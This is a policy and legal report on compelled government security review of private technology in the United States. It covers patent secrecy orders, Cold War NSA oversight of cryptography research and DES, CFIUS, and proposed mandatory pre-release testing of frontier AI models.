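# Compelled Security Review of Private Technology: Patent Secrecy, Encryption Export Controls, CFIUS Agreements and Frontier AI Testing

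## Compelled security review and the three American regimes

In a compelled security review, the government examines privately owned technology on security grounds, and the owner cannot refuse without losing something it needs or breaking the law. The United States has run such reviews for decades in three fields. Defence agencies read certain patent applications and can keep the inventions in them secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects government communications, helps review encryption products before their makers sell them abroad. An interagency committee examines foreign investments in American businesses and attaches security conditions to some of them.

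Much government inspection falls outside the definition. When the Pentagon audits a contractor's plant, it acts as a customer, and the firm agreed to the audit when it signed the contract. The distinction is a little blurred, since a contractor also accepts inspection to keep something it wants. But the Pentagon is checking work it pays for, whereas a compelled security review examines technology that belongs to someone else and that the government may not want to buy. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey of legal powers, makes much the same distinction, listing conditions on federal contracts under one heading and export controls and investment review under others.

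Product-safety regulators check whether a medicine or an airliner will hurt people who use it as intended before it reaches the market, whereas security reviewers worry about how a foreign army or a criminal could use technology that works as designed. This difference affects how open the process can be. A drug company can usually read the standard it has to meet. For AI models, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified benchmark and for officials to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

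Voluntary testing is harder to separate from compelled review, because a legal text can call testing voluntary whatever happens to a developer that refuses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit, tests AI models under agreements with developers including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent institute, NIST. If a developer can decline and carry on as before, the testing is fully voluntary. Most foreign investment filings are also formally voluntary, but the government can review an unreported deal, and force a sale, for as long as the deal exists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). Many firms therefore file without any legal duty to do so, and their filings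 still count as compelled review. Critics now make the same argument about AI testing. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calls it voluntary "in name only", because the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to pull two models by the developer Anthropic from public access. The Center is an advocacy group that opposes the administration, but it is right to judge the testing by the consequences of refusing.

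### What each firm is asking for

Patent secrecy rests on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which became law on 1 February 1952 and now appears in the U.S. Code under *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*. The Commissioner of Patents shows applications that might harm national security to the Secretary of Defense and other agencies designated by the President, including the Department of Homeland Security since 2003. If one of those agencies concludes that publication would be detrimental, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the applicant to disclose the invention. A patent gives its holder the right to stop others from using an invention for a term of years. Governments grant that right in return for publication, which the defence agencies may want to prevent.

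Encryption comes under export law. For most of the field's history, two statutes divided it. The State Department ran the stricter controls, on products that counted as military, under the Arms Export Control Act, and the Commerce Department handled the rest under the Export Administration Act (Grimmett, 2001, *Encryption Export Controls*). Congress replaced the basis of the Commerce controls in 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002, runs export controls on "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Under the current BIS rule, requests about encryption products also go to a reviewer at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. In exchange for permission to sell abroad, a firm gives the government information as well as control. A National Academies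 report on cryptography policy observed that licensing let officials learn in detail what the products could do.

The Treasury Secretary chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which brings several agencies together to review foreign investments for security risks. Its nine members include the heads of Defense, Justice, Commerce and Homeland Security. Its powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act. Congress wrote the review into law in 1988, amid worry about Japanese firms buying defense suppliers, and gave the committee its own statutory authority in 2007. A 2018 law extended its reach to some minority stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Buyers and sellers want clearance because it gives them what CFIUS calls a safe harbor, meaning that the committee can reopen the deal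 later only in narrow circumstances.

In all three regimes, the government's authority begins with a request for a patent, an export licence or clearance of a foreign deal. An inventor who keeps a method as a trade secret files no application for the defence agencies to read. An encryption company that ships nothing abroad needs no export licence, and a start-up that raises all its money from Americans has no foreign deal to clear. Firms and inventors can choose whether to enter these regimes, but once they do, the law restricts how they can leave. Parties who want to withdraw a CFIUS filing need the committee's approval, and an inventor who publishes despite a secrecy order can lose the invention and every claim for compensation.

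This design leaves gaps wherever people can spread a technology without asking the government for anything. Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *AI Policy Levers*, expected secrecy orders to play a limited role in AI because they apply only to patent applications, while AI researchers put new results online almost at once. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, argues that export and investment controls have a similar gap because they depend on a transaction, and sharing open-source software involves none.

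A developer that launches a new AI model for American customers is in a similar position. It needs no patent, and no clearance from CFIUS unless foreign money is involved. An article in Just Security argues that the President could not lawfully require a permit for such launches unless an existing or new statute authorized it. The government can still make some demands of a firm that has not applied for anything. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. That power covers information and records, though, and a report gives the government much less than access to the model itself would.

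### The five parts of a review

Apart from that hold, the regimes differ in almost every way. They can still be compared part by part, because any such review has a trigger, a form of access, a time limit, possible outcomes and some remedies for the firm.

The trigger is the act by a private party that brings its technology under review. According to BIS's *License Exception ENC*, a guide to the main route for exporting encryption, a company must send in a classification request before exporting certain network infrastructure equipment. The same goes for encryption source code that is not publicly available. A good trigger is an event that both sides can recognise when it happens, such as the export of a router.

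Access means what the reviewers get to see. For patents, this is the application, the inventor's written description of how the invention works. The statute does not provide for visits to the inventor's workshop. Everyone who reads the application must sign a dated acknowledgement, which goes into the file so that there is a list of possible sources if the contents later leak.

A firm can plan around a review if it knows how long the wait will be. Makers of mass-market encryption products, those sold to the general public, once had to wait 30 days for a technical review before exporting. In 2010 BIS dropped the wait for most of these products and kept it for a few categories. A secrecy order is much harder to plan around because it runs for a year, and the agency that requested it can have it renewed every year for as long as the agency finds that the national interest requires secrecy.

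The possible outcomes of a review can include conditions as well as approval or refusal. CFIUS can clear a deal or send it to the President, who can prohibit it. It can also use a mitigation agreement, a binding contract in which the parties accept security conditions in return for clearance. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 presidential prohibitions in the history of the process, two of which the government never enforced. In 2025 the committee adopted mitigation measures for 25 of the 207 full notices it received, and at the end of that year it was monitoring 234 sets of agreements and conditions. On these figures, most of the committee's lasting control over companies comes from conditions. The threat of a prohibition, though rarely carried out, presumably helps explain why firms accept them.

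Remedies are what the firm can do if it objects or suffers a loss. An inventor under a secrecy order can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and can claim compensation from the agency that asked for the order. If the inventor and the agency cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers just compensation. The remedy is real but has an obvious weakness, because the appeal goes to another department of the same government and the agency that owes the money makes the first valuation.

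### Frontier models and why officials want to test them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. That level changes, so a model that counted in 2024 may be ordinary two years later. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, defines the term by ability. It covers any model that shows, or that someone could modify to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. This definition is harder to apply than a trigger such as the filing of a patent application, because nobody can be sure that a model meets it until somebody has tested the model.

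Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who holds them can run the model without the developer's permission and can alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. This makes weights a developer's most valuable asset and the most dangerous one to lose. The Senate bill would require developers to give an NSA centre access to the weights and the software needed to run the model. That is more than any patent examiner has ever asked for, since a patent application only describes an invention and the weights are the working product.

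Reviewers have reason to want more than a description of a model, because developers do not program its abilities in one by one and no specification lists them all. In a capability test, evaluators look for these abilities by giving the model tasks, such as finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it, and recording how far it gets. They often want a version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. According to NIST, developers frequently supply CAISI with models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had not yet seen.

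The tests are meant to address the risk of misuse. Bullock and colleagues describe terrorist groups or hostile states using a model to acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or to attack critical infrastructure through computer networks. With weapons, the fear is that a model could supply expertise that has so far been scarce. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Cyber ability has more defensive value than weapons expertise. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps the people who repair them as much as the people who break in, so it matters a great deal who gets it first.

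That is one argument for testing before release. Executive Order 14409 pairs early government access with early access for "trusted partners", so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their systems before attackers have the same tool. The other argument is that a release can be hard or impossible to reverse. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them.

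In December 2026 federal testing is still voluntary on paper. The executive order asks developers for up to 30 days of access and disclaims any mandatory licensing. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finished the detailed framework in August without publishing it. The Senate bill would require access at least 21 days before release, with fines of $100,000 a day or more for noncompliance, but developers could still ignore the NSA's advice. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends, but expects the issue may carry over into 2027. Congress would then have to settle a trigger, a form of access, a time limit, a set of outcomes and some remedies, none of which exist yet for this technology. The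 country has already tried answers to these questions in its rules on patents, encryption and foreign investment.

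## Patent secrecy orders

Patent secrecy began as a wartime measure. During the First World War, Congress let the Commissioner of Patents hold back inventions until the fighting ended, and the government revived the practice for the Second. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), a law review article on private inventors, links the permanent law, the Invention Secrecy Act, to the peace treaty the United States was about to sign with Japan in 1951. The return of peace would automatically have opened the nearly 2,400 applications still under secrecy orders, and the Act kept them closed.

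The one-year limit on secrecy orders does not apply during a national emergency declared by the president, when an order lasts until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency President Truman declared in 1950 kept orders in force without renewal for nearly three decades. Agencies have had to request renewal of each order every year only since 1979.

### From application to order

Suppose an engineer in Ohio, with no government job, contract or grant, designs a compact solar generator and applies for a patent. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens her application on arrival, like every other, for subject matter that might affect national security. It also screens provisional applications, which inventors file first to secure an early date. According to USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing* (2023), a chapter of its examiners' manual, designated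 staff do the initial screening, but every other examiner must also watch for sensitive material, including anything an applicant adds by amendment.

Twenty-five of the patent office's nearly 9,000 examiners do the first screening as a side duty, spending a little over two minutes on each application. These figures come from a court motion that two federal employees' unions filed in October 2025, described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*. The unions were fighting an executive order that took away their bargaining rights on security grounds, so they had reason to make the screening look minor. But with some 600,000 applications a year, two minutes each comes to about 800 hours per screener, well over a third of a working year.

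Screeners check patent applications for subjects on the Patent Security Category Review List, which the defence agencies supply and the government keeps classified. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long tracked invention secrecy, obtained the 1971 edition through a freedom-of-information request. Nestor notes that it includes chemical warfare agents, inflatable boats, noise devices for psychological warfare and solar photovoltaic generators. One entry covers any weapons system with components "that would bring about a unique result or results", which could describe almost any new weapon. Later editions have been released almost entirely blacked out, so applicants cannot find out whether solar generators are still listed. The standard application form has a box about secrecy orders, but neither the form nor the regulation it cites explains which subjects are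 sensitive.

If the screener flags the generator, the defence agencies inspect the application. Under the U.S. Code, the Commissioner refers a private application when disclosure "might" harm national security, but a secrecy order can follow only if an agency concludes that disclosure "would be" detrimental. When the government has a property interest in the invention, for instance because it paid for the research, "might" is enough for the order as well. In the 1990s about 3 per cent of applications fell within the listed categories, and 5 to 10 per cent of those the military reviewed received orders.

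The agencies try to finish within six months, because an inventor whose application has been on file that long may apply abroad without permission. They often take longer, according to uspto.report, a site that reposts the patent office's answers to common questions, and the office has very little power to cut a review short. The office also delays publication during a review, until at least six months after filing or three months after the referral, whichever is later. This makes little difference to most applicants, because the office ordinarily waits 18 months before publishing an application.

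Section 181 does not define "detrimental to the national security". It does not require the agency to hear from the inventor before it decides, or to give her reasons. In 2012 the patent office asked for public comment on also holding back patents whose publication would hurt the nation's economic security. Congress has not adopted the idea.

### What an order forbids

The order reaches the engineer and her attorney in separate letters. USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* describes three types. Type I covers unclassified critical technology with a military or space use that the Defense Department may keep from the public. It works mainly as an export restriction. The owner can use the information widely at home and apply for patents in 18 countries that have security agreements with the United States. Type II covers classified or classifiable material whose owner has a security agreement with the Defense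 Department, and it puts the application under the same rules as other classified papers. Type III covers all other cases, including orders requested by agencies outside the Defense Department.

The engineer has no security agreement, so a Type II order does not apply to her. A Type III order bars her from revealing the invention to anyone who did not already know of it, including her own employees, unless the Commissioner consents in writing. Many Type III orders come with a standard permit that relaxes this rule.

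The ban applies to the invention, so it covers unpublished details and any other patent application that contains a significant part of the same material. If the engineer has already shown the design to an American investor in the United States, she must also promptly tell him about the order and the penalties. If she has shown it to a foreign national, she must not tell that person about the order, but must instead report the disclosure to the patent office, including the date, the person's name and address, and what she revealed.

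Meanwhile the office continues to examine her application, using examiners with security clearances who work in a secure location, according to USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases*. If they find the generator patentable, they send a notice saying so and the case stops there. If they reject it, she has to appeal on time to keep the application pending, but the appeal board will not normally hear the appeal until the order ends. An agency can also have the application sealed if it shows that the examination itself would endanger the national interest.

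An inventor who needs to show the design to a manufacturer or an investor can petition for a permit and must explain why. To apply abroad, she must name the countries and everyone who will handle the papers, and vouch for those people's "loyalty and integrity". Companies that must share secret applications routinely can ask for a general permit, which usually depends on the recipients' security clearances.

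### Getting an order lifted

An inventor's easiest way out of a secrecy order may be to ask the agency behind it informally which passages worry it and offer to delete them. Patent law requires the remaining text to still explain to a skilled reader how to make the invention, so this won't work if the sensitive passage describes the core of the invention.

She can also petition the Commissioner to rescind the order. The rules single out one ground, that facts make the order "ineffectual or futile", and call for copies of any earlier patents or publications she relies on. Proving that a design is already public is much easier than showing that disclosure would do no harm, since, as Nestor points out, the applicant may not know why the agency picked out the application. The Commissioner also has little independent say, because the statute provides for lifting an order when the agencies that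 requested it report that disclosure is no longer harmful.

After a refusal, the engineer has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who notifies both her and the agency of a hearing. Nestor thinks the appeal is unlikely to succeed. The patent attorney Steve Hansen says in a video titled *Your patent sucks* (2026) that an inventor cannot go to court to have the order lifted. In theory, an inventor might be able to challenge the order on constitutional grounds, because an order on a private inventor stops speech before it happens, which American courts seldom allow. But the Federation of American Scientists (2013) observed that nobody seemed to have brought such a challenge, and Nestor found that challenges of any kind are still rare.

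### Filing abroad and the penalties

Section 184 gives American screeners a chance to read inventions made in the United States before a foreign patent office does, so inventors cannot avoid review by applying abroad first. An inventor needs a licence from the Commissioner to apply in another country until six months after her American filing. According to USPTO's *Foreign Filing Licenses*, each American application also counts as a request for this licence, and the filing receipt usually shows whether the office has granted it. If she has not filed in the United States, she must send the office a copy of the material with her licence request.

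After six months without a secrecy order, an inventor may file abroad without a licence, but a later order can remove that freedom. An inventor who files abroad without a required licence cannot get an American patent on the invention, and any patent already issued is invalid. The patent office can excuse a genuine error by granting a licence retroactively if the application contained nothing that would have called for secrecy. The applicant must explain the error with supporting evidence and must have sought the licence diligently after discovering it.

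It is also a crime to wilfully file abroad in breach of section 184, or to wilfully disclose an invention while knowing that it is under a secrecy order. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a $10,000 fine or both. The fine is small for a large company, but forfeiture of the invention, which takes effect from the date of the violation, could cost it far more. The forfeiture rule does not contain the word "wilfully", and it covers disclosures by the inventor's heirs, buyers and legal representatives, and by others in a close legal relationship with them.

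### How many orders there are

The patent office's yearly counts are the main public evidence of how the system operates. The table combines counts from the Federation of American Scientists (2016, 2017), its later article on 2018, and its *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which runs to 2024. The federal fiscal year ends on 30 September. "John Doe" orders cover private inventions in which the government has no property interest.

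| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 49 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The figures for 2025 are less well supported than the rest. Hansen gives the total and the 18 John Doe orders. The numbers of new and lifted orders come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web article whose stated date is too early for it to include 2025 figures. These numbers are consistent with the official total for 2024, since 6,471 plus 102 new orders minus 30 lifted orders equals the 2025 total of 6,543.

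Agencies renew nearly all secrecy orders. From 2020 to 2024 they ended only 81 of about 6,000, so the one-year limit has done little to end secrecy. Some inventions stay secret until they are useless. An application filed in 1936 for a device to encode messages by hand became a patent in 2000. When the Federation asked whether any of the inventions released in 2018 had since been patented, the patent office had no record of one.

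Nestor writes that the vast majority of the orders concern inventions by the government or its contractors, rather than by people like the engineer. None of the 356 new orders in 2024 were John Doe orders. The Navy asked for 168 of them and the Air Force for 113. New Type II orders, which cover domestic classified material, rose from 8 to 94 in one year, which suggests that much of the jump came from military research programmes. A contractor that already works under secrecy rules loses little from such an order.

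The John Doe column is therefore a better measure of compelled review. From 2020 to 2024, the government imposed only about 15 John Doe orders a year on private inventors. These orders made up roughly half of all new orders in 2018, 2020 and 2021. The count then fell to 1 in 2022 and returned to 25 in 2023. Because the selection criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether policy changed or different inventions came in.

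The unions' 2025 motion puts the number of secrecy orders at about 50 a year. That was accurate for 2020 and 2021, when the office recorded 45 and 61, but it is too low for every later year and less than a seventh of the 2024 total of 356. The unions may have used an old number. Some reports attribute the figure to a sworn declaration by Robert Stoll, a former Commissioner of Patents, but IPWatchdog attributes it to the motion, and the part of the declaration it quotes is about how few employees do this work. The correct figure would not have undermined the unions' argument, since even 356 orders is about one for every 1,700 applications.

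### Compensation

Section 183 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code lets a patent applicant claim compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order and for the government's use of the invention after learning of it from the application. Anyone who has inherited or bought the rights can also claim, but people who made the invention while working full time for the government cannot.

The right to claim compensation begins only when the patent office tells the applicant that the invention would qualify for a patent if not for the secrecy order. It ends six years after the patent issues. An inventor can therefore lose sales for years before she can make a claim. If an agency has the application sealed so that nobody may examine it, the right might not begin until the secrecy ends.

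If she and the agency behind the order cannot settle, she can take whatever it pays her, up to the 75 per cent cap, and sue for the rest in the Court of Federal Claims or her local federal district court. The cap is therefore not an automatic loss of a quarter of the invention's value, as critics sometimes describe it, although that description is fair enough for an inventor who cannot afford a lawsuit. An owner who never applied to the agency can still sue once the patent has issued.

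Proving the loss is the hard part. Hansen notes that the damages cannot be speculative, and an invention that has never reached the market has no sales, customers or licence fees from which to calculate them. The order also prevents the inventor from showing the design to buyers to find out what they would pay. She also cannot use the order as proof of the invention's value, because the examination manual states that an order does not indicate value or mean that the government has adopted the invention or plans to.

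In the 1950s the government also tried to keep such claims out of court. In *Robinson v. United States* (1956), it argued that an inventor could not sue if the agency had refused to pay anything, but the court disagreed. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), which concerned a method of hiding objects from radar, the government argued that the suit had to wait until it lifted the secrecy order, which could have meant waiting forever. The federal appeals court in New York rejected this and held that a judge could try such a case behind closed doors. It reasoned that the Act was meant to encourage people to invent things of military value and submit them to the government, and that inventors would have little reason to do so if they could never collect.

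Halpern's victory allowed inventors to take their claims to court, but it did not make their losses easier to prove. A more recent case suggests what a claim may be worth. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in May 2014 over a secrecy order on their invention. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, an index of documents on the subject, the judge dismissed part of the case in September 2015 and let the rest proceed. The Air Force settled that December for $63,000. That may have been a reasonable price for the invention, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a contested federal lawsuit.

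Awards are rare partly because few private inventors receive secrecy orders. Those who do must start their claims late, with evidence missing, against a government that may be keeping the relevant facts classified. Proving a loss would be difficult in practice under either Section 183 or the constitutional rule that the government must pay for private property it takes.

### Davida, the Phasorphone and the House inquiry

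In the two best-known private cases, publicity got the secrecy order lifted, which the formal remedies seldom do. In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on his patent application for a device to encipher computer data. The NSA had requested the order. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly and to officials in Washington, and the government lifted the order that June. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later attributed the order to a bureaucratic error.

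Also in April 1978, Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle received a secrecy order. They had used their own money to develop the Phasorphone, an inexpensive scrambler that made telephone and citizens' band radio conversations unintelligible to eavesdroppers, and they planned to sell it to the public. Nicolai told the press and Congress about the order, and the government had lifted it by October.

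Both campaigns succeeded because the inventors could complain about the orders without explaining how their devices worked. The NSA was also arguing with academic cryptographers over the publication of research at the time, which made bad headlines more damaging. The two cases are weak evidence that publicity usually works, since inventors who complained and failed, or who kept quiet, are much less likely to have become famous. The NSA has since become a minor user of the Act, at least by the official count, sponsoring only 2 of the 674 new orders from fiscal 2020 to 2024.

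The two affairs helped prompt Congress to examine the Act. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations held hearings in February, March and August 1980 on what it called the government's classification of private ideas. The committee concluded in its report, which Nestor quotes, that an inventor's right to compensation "appears more illusory than real". It also found that Congress had never given a proper reason for peacetime secrecy and had relied on Truman's emergency when it passed the Act.

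Little changed as a result. Congress has amended section 181 only once since then, in 1999, when the patent office was about to start publishing applications before granting patents. The amendment let the office withhold those publications as well as the patents themselves.

### What secrecy did to invention in wartime

The inquiry dealt mainly with fairness to inventors. It is harder to establish whether secrecy also slows invention, because the most sensitive cases are hidden from researchers. The economist Daniel Gross avoided this problem in his working paper *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019) by examining more than 11,000 patent applications that the government ordered secret during the Second World War. The orders were concentrated in radar, electronics, synthetic materials and other advanced fields important to the war effort.

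The government lifted nearly all of these orders together when the war ended. This helps researchers because the release date did not depend on the merits of each invention, and the once-secret applications can be read today. Gross could therefore compare the classes of technology that the orders had affected with classes they had largely left alone, and follow what firms patented in each after the war.

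Firms moved their patenting away from the affected classes, and the shift was still visible in 1960, about fifteen years after the orders ended. Gross also found that secrecy held back the commercial use of the inventions and reduced later invention that built on them. An engineer cannot improve on a circuit she doesn't know about, and she may waste months reinventing it.

The orders do seem to have kept the technology out of public sources such as journals and catalogues. This was a real but limited success for the programme, because enemies could still obtain the technology by other means. The Soviet Union, for example, used spies to obtain American proximity fuses, which set off a shell when it comes near its target.

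No method can fully correct for the way officials chose the fields in this comparison. They chose them for their importance to the war, and demand in those fields was bound to change when it ended. Some of the shift in patenting could therefore reflect cancelled military contracts. The drop in follow-on invention is harder to explain that way, because peacetime buyers were keen on electronics and synthetic materials.

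Peacetime secrecy orders probably do not cause the broad retreat from whole fields seen in the 1940s, because they are much rarer. The wartime programme imposed over 11,000 orders in about five years, many of them on companies that could expect more. A firm with many secrecy orders in radio had good reason to try another field. From 2020 to 2024 the government imposed 76 on private inventors, and hardly anyone plans research around a risk of one in tens of thousands. The damage to a single invention may well be worse today, however, because a modern order can last for decades, while the wartime orders ended within a few years.

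Evidence from the peacetime Act also points to a loss of follow-on work. In *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues matched inventions that had been under secrecy orders with similar ones that had not. They found far fewer later inventions building on the secret ones, whether they counted citations or compared the wording of patents, and the gap remained after the orders ended. Together with Gross's results, this makes it fairly safe to say that secrecy suppresses later work on the inventions it covers. At the current number of secrecy orders, the total loss to private research is probably small.

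### Inventions the patent office never sees

Screening begins only when somebody files an application, so it misses much of what inventors do beforehand. American patent law gives inventors a one-year grace period in which they can describe an invention in public and still apply for a patent. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, which reformed the patent system from 2013, weakened secrecy orders by widening the exceptions that allow earlier disclosure, particularly disclosure abroad. An engineer who presents a generator at a conference in March and files in September may receive a secrecy order on a design that hundreds of people have already seen. Nestor would narrow the exceptions for inventions placed under secrecy orders, and would have the government give inventors more notice of which subjects are at risk of an order.

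More notice would help inventors who want to comply, but it would also tell those who fear an order when to avoid the patent office. They already have reasons to avoid it. Filing could bring a ban on disclosure, backed by the threat of prison, and they may never be able to prove a claim for compensation. Defence agencies therefore see the work of people who want a patent enough to take that risk, or who don't know about it. If the engineer keeps her drawings private and sells finished generators to her neighbours, no screener will review her design.

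## NSA review of cryptography research in the Cold War

By the late 1970s, university researchers had begun to publish serious work on cryptography. This worried the NSA because a secrecy order could not block publication of a paper whose author had never applied for a patent.

The NSA worried that published research could teach foreign governments to build better ciphers or to notice that their own were weak. It also worried that an outsider might publish a principle that a secret American device relied on. Such devices last for decades. Wallerstein (1982) wrote in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the NSA was then designing equipment to stay in use through 2030.

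### Ciphers as munitions

Until the 1970s, soldiers, diplomats and spies were almost the only users of advanced ciphers, and American export law treated cipher machines as military goods. Speech scramblers, privacy devices and cryptographic devices were on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of arms that required an export licence. The NSA did the technical evaluation of applications to export these devices. The trade was worth only $1.8 million in fiscal 1979.

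The controls also covered "technical data", which included any unclassified information that someone could use to design, make or operate a listed item. Disclosing such data to a foreigner counted as exporting it, even inside the United States, at a symposium for example. A mathematician who explained a new cipher to an audience in Chicago might therefore have needed an arms export licence if a French colleague was in the room. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations' report on the inquiry that followed the secrecy orders of 1978, examined these rules.

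The export rules for journal papers were almost circular. They exempted information that anyone could buy or read in a public library, so a paper could be sent abroad freely once it was published. But a footnote made authors responsible for obtaining any government approval they needed to publish, and a Commerce Department contractor noted that publishing might itself be a violation.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional to the extent that they restrained private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The office thought that prepublication review, in which authors submit papers to an agency before publishing them, might be lawful with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, disagreed. The opinion was not public until a House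 subcommittee released it in 1980.

In February 1980, the State Department tried to calm researchers by announcing that the rules did not cover basic theory and that the footnote did not oblige anyone to submit papers for review. But the rules still covered algorithms with an advanced cryptographic use, and speakers still needed approval before disclosing technical data to foreigners. The concession was smaller than it sounded, because much of cryptography consists of inventing algorithms.

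Researchers had some reason to take the threat seriously. That same month the Commerce Department, which had its own rules on technical data, made the organisers of a California conference on computer memory withdraw invitations to Soviet and East European scientists.

### The 56-bit standard

In 1973 and 1974 the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, invited proposals for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified computer data. IBM submitted one, and the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it. The bureau issued the result in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and many businesses adopted it too.

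DES scrambles data using a key, a string of binary digits (bits) that the sender and receiver share. An attacker who knows the method can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the work. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key and the final standard had a 56-bit key, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The change reduced the number of possible keys from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion.

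Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher it could break. At a workshop in August 1976, the bureau's officials estimated that their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought a special-purpose computer costing $10 million to $12 million could try them all in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

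The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's staff report, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had helped indirectly with another part of the design, but had not tampered with the design.

The critics were right that the key was much weaker than the original, but they seem to have been wrong about a hidden flaw. The National Research Council found that some of the NSA's other suggestions appeared to have strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack few people knew about then. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes a member of one of the evaluation teams, who insisted that the agency had wanted the algorithm to be as strong as possible and said the evaluators had never expected DES to last as long as it did. His account fits the changes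 that strengthened DES better than it fits the shortened key.

Outsiders could not settle the question in the 1970s because IBM would not publish all its design criteria. An IBM participant told one of the bureau's workshops that the company had applied to export the algorithm and discovered that it had unknowingly used classified design principles. The NSA asked IBM not to reveal them, and IBM agreed. IBM presumably found the request hard to refuse, since it needed an export licence and the NSA was evaluating its application.

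### A warning letter and a grant

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to warn the society that some of the papers for a symposium it had planned might violate arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to be an NSA employee. The symposium programme included work by Martin Hellman and others at Stanford University related to public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key.

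The IEEE went ahead with the symposium. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally, and the government took no action. The Senate staff concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative and that the government had not harassed researchers, but also that vague regulations were creating uncertainty that harmed scholarship. The rules were vague enough that Meyer's letter, even if he acted alone, led professors to consult their universities' lawyers.

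In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. The NSF had already looked for such a directive covering research and found none. It agreed to let the NSA comment on grant proposals, but its programme officer would not accept a recommendation to reject a proposal if the reasons were secret.

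This arrangement came under strain in August 1980. The NSF told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA public-key cipher, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman called him the next day and said the NSA wanted to pay for the work instead. Adleman did not want the agency's money, partly because he feared it might later try to classify his results.

The NSF approved the grant that December with a new condition that required Adleman to report any result that might need classification and delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials decided. He had to accept the condition to get the money, which made this a mild form of compelled review. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected to the same wording for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated a different version.

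### Inman's proposal

Inman wanted a more general solution. In October 1978 he gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and indicated that the agency would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act. That law can make information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen with no government connection came up with it.

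In a speech in January 1979, he said he knew of no legal limit on publishing private cryptographic research within the United States, and he thought this dangerous. He thought any new restriction should apply only to a small core of critical information. He also thought the government should have to justify the restriction before a court, perhaps a special one that could handle secrets, and promptly compensate anyone who lost money. At least on paper, this was far more protection than an inventor had under a secrecy order.

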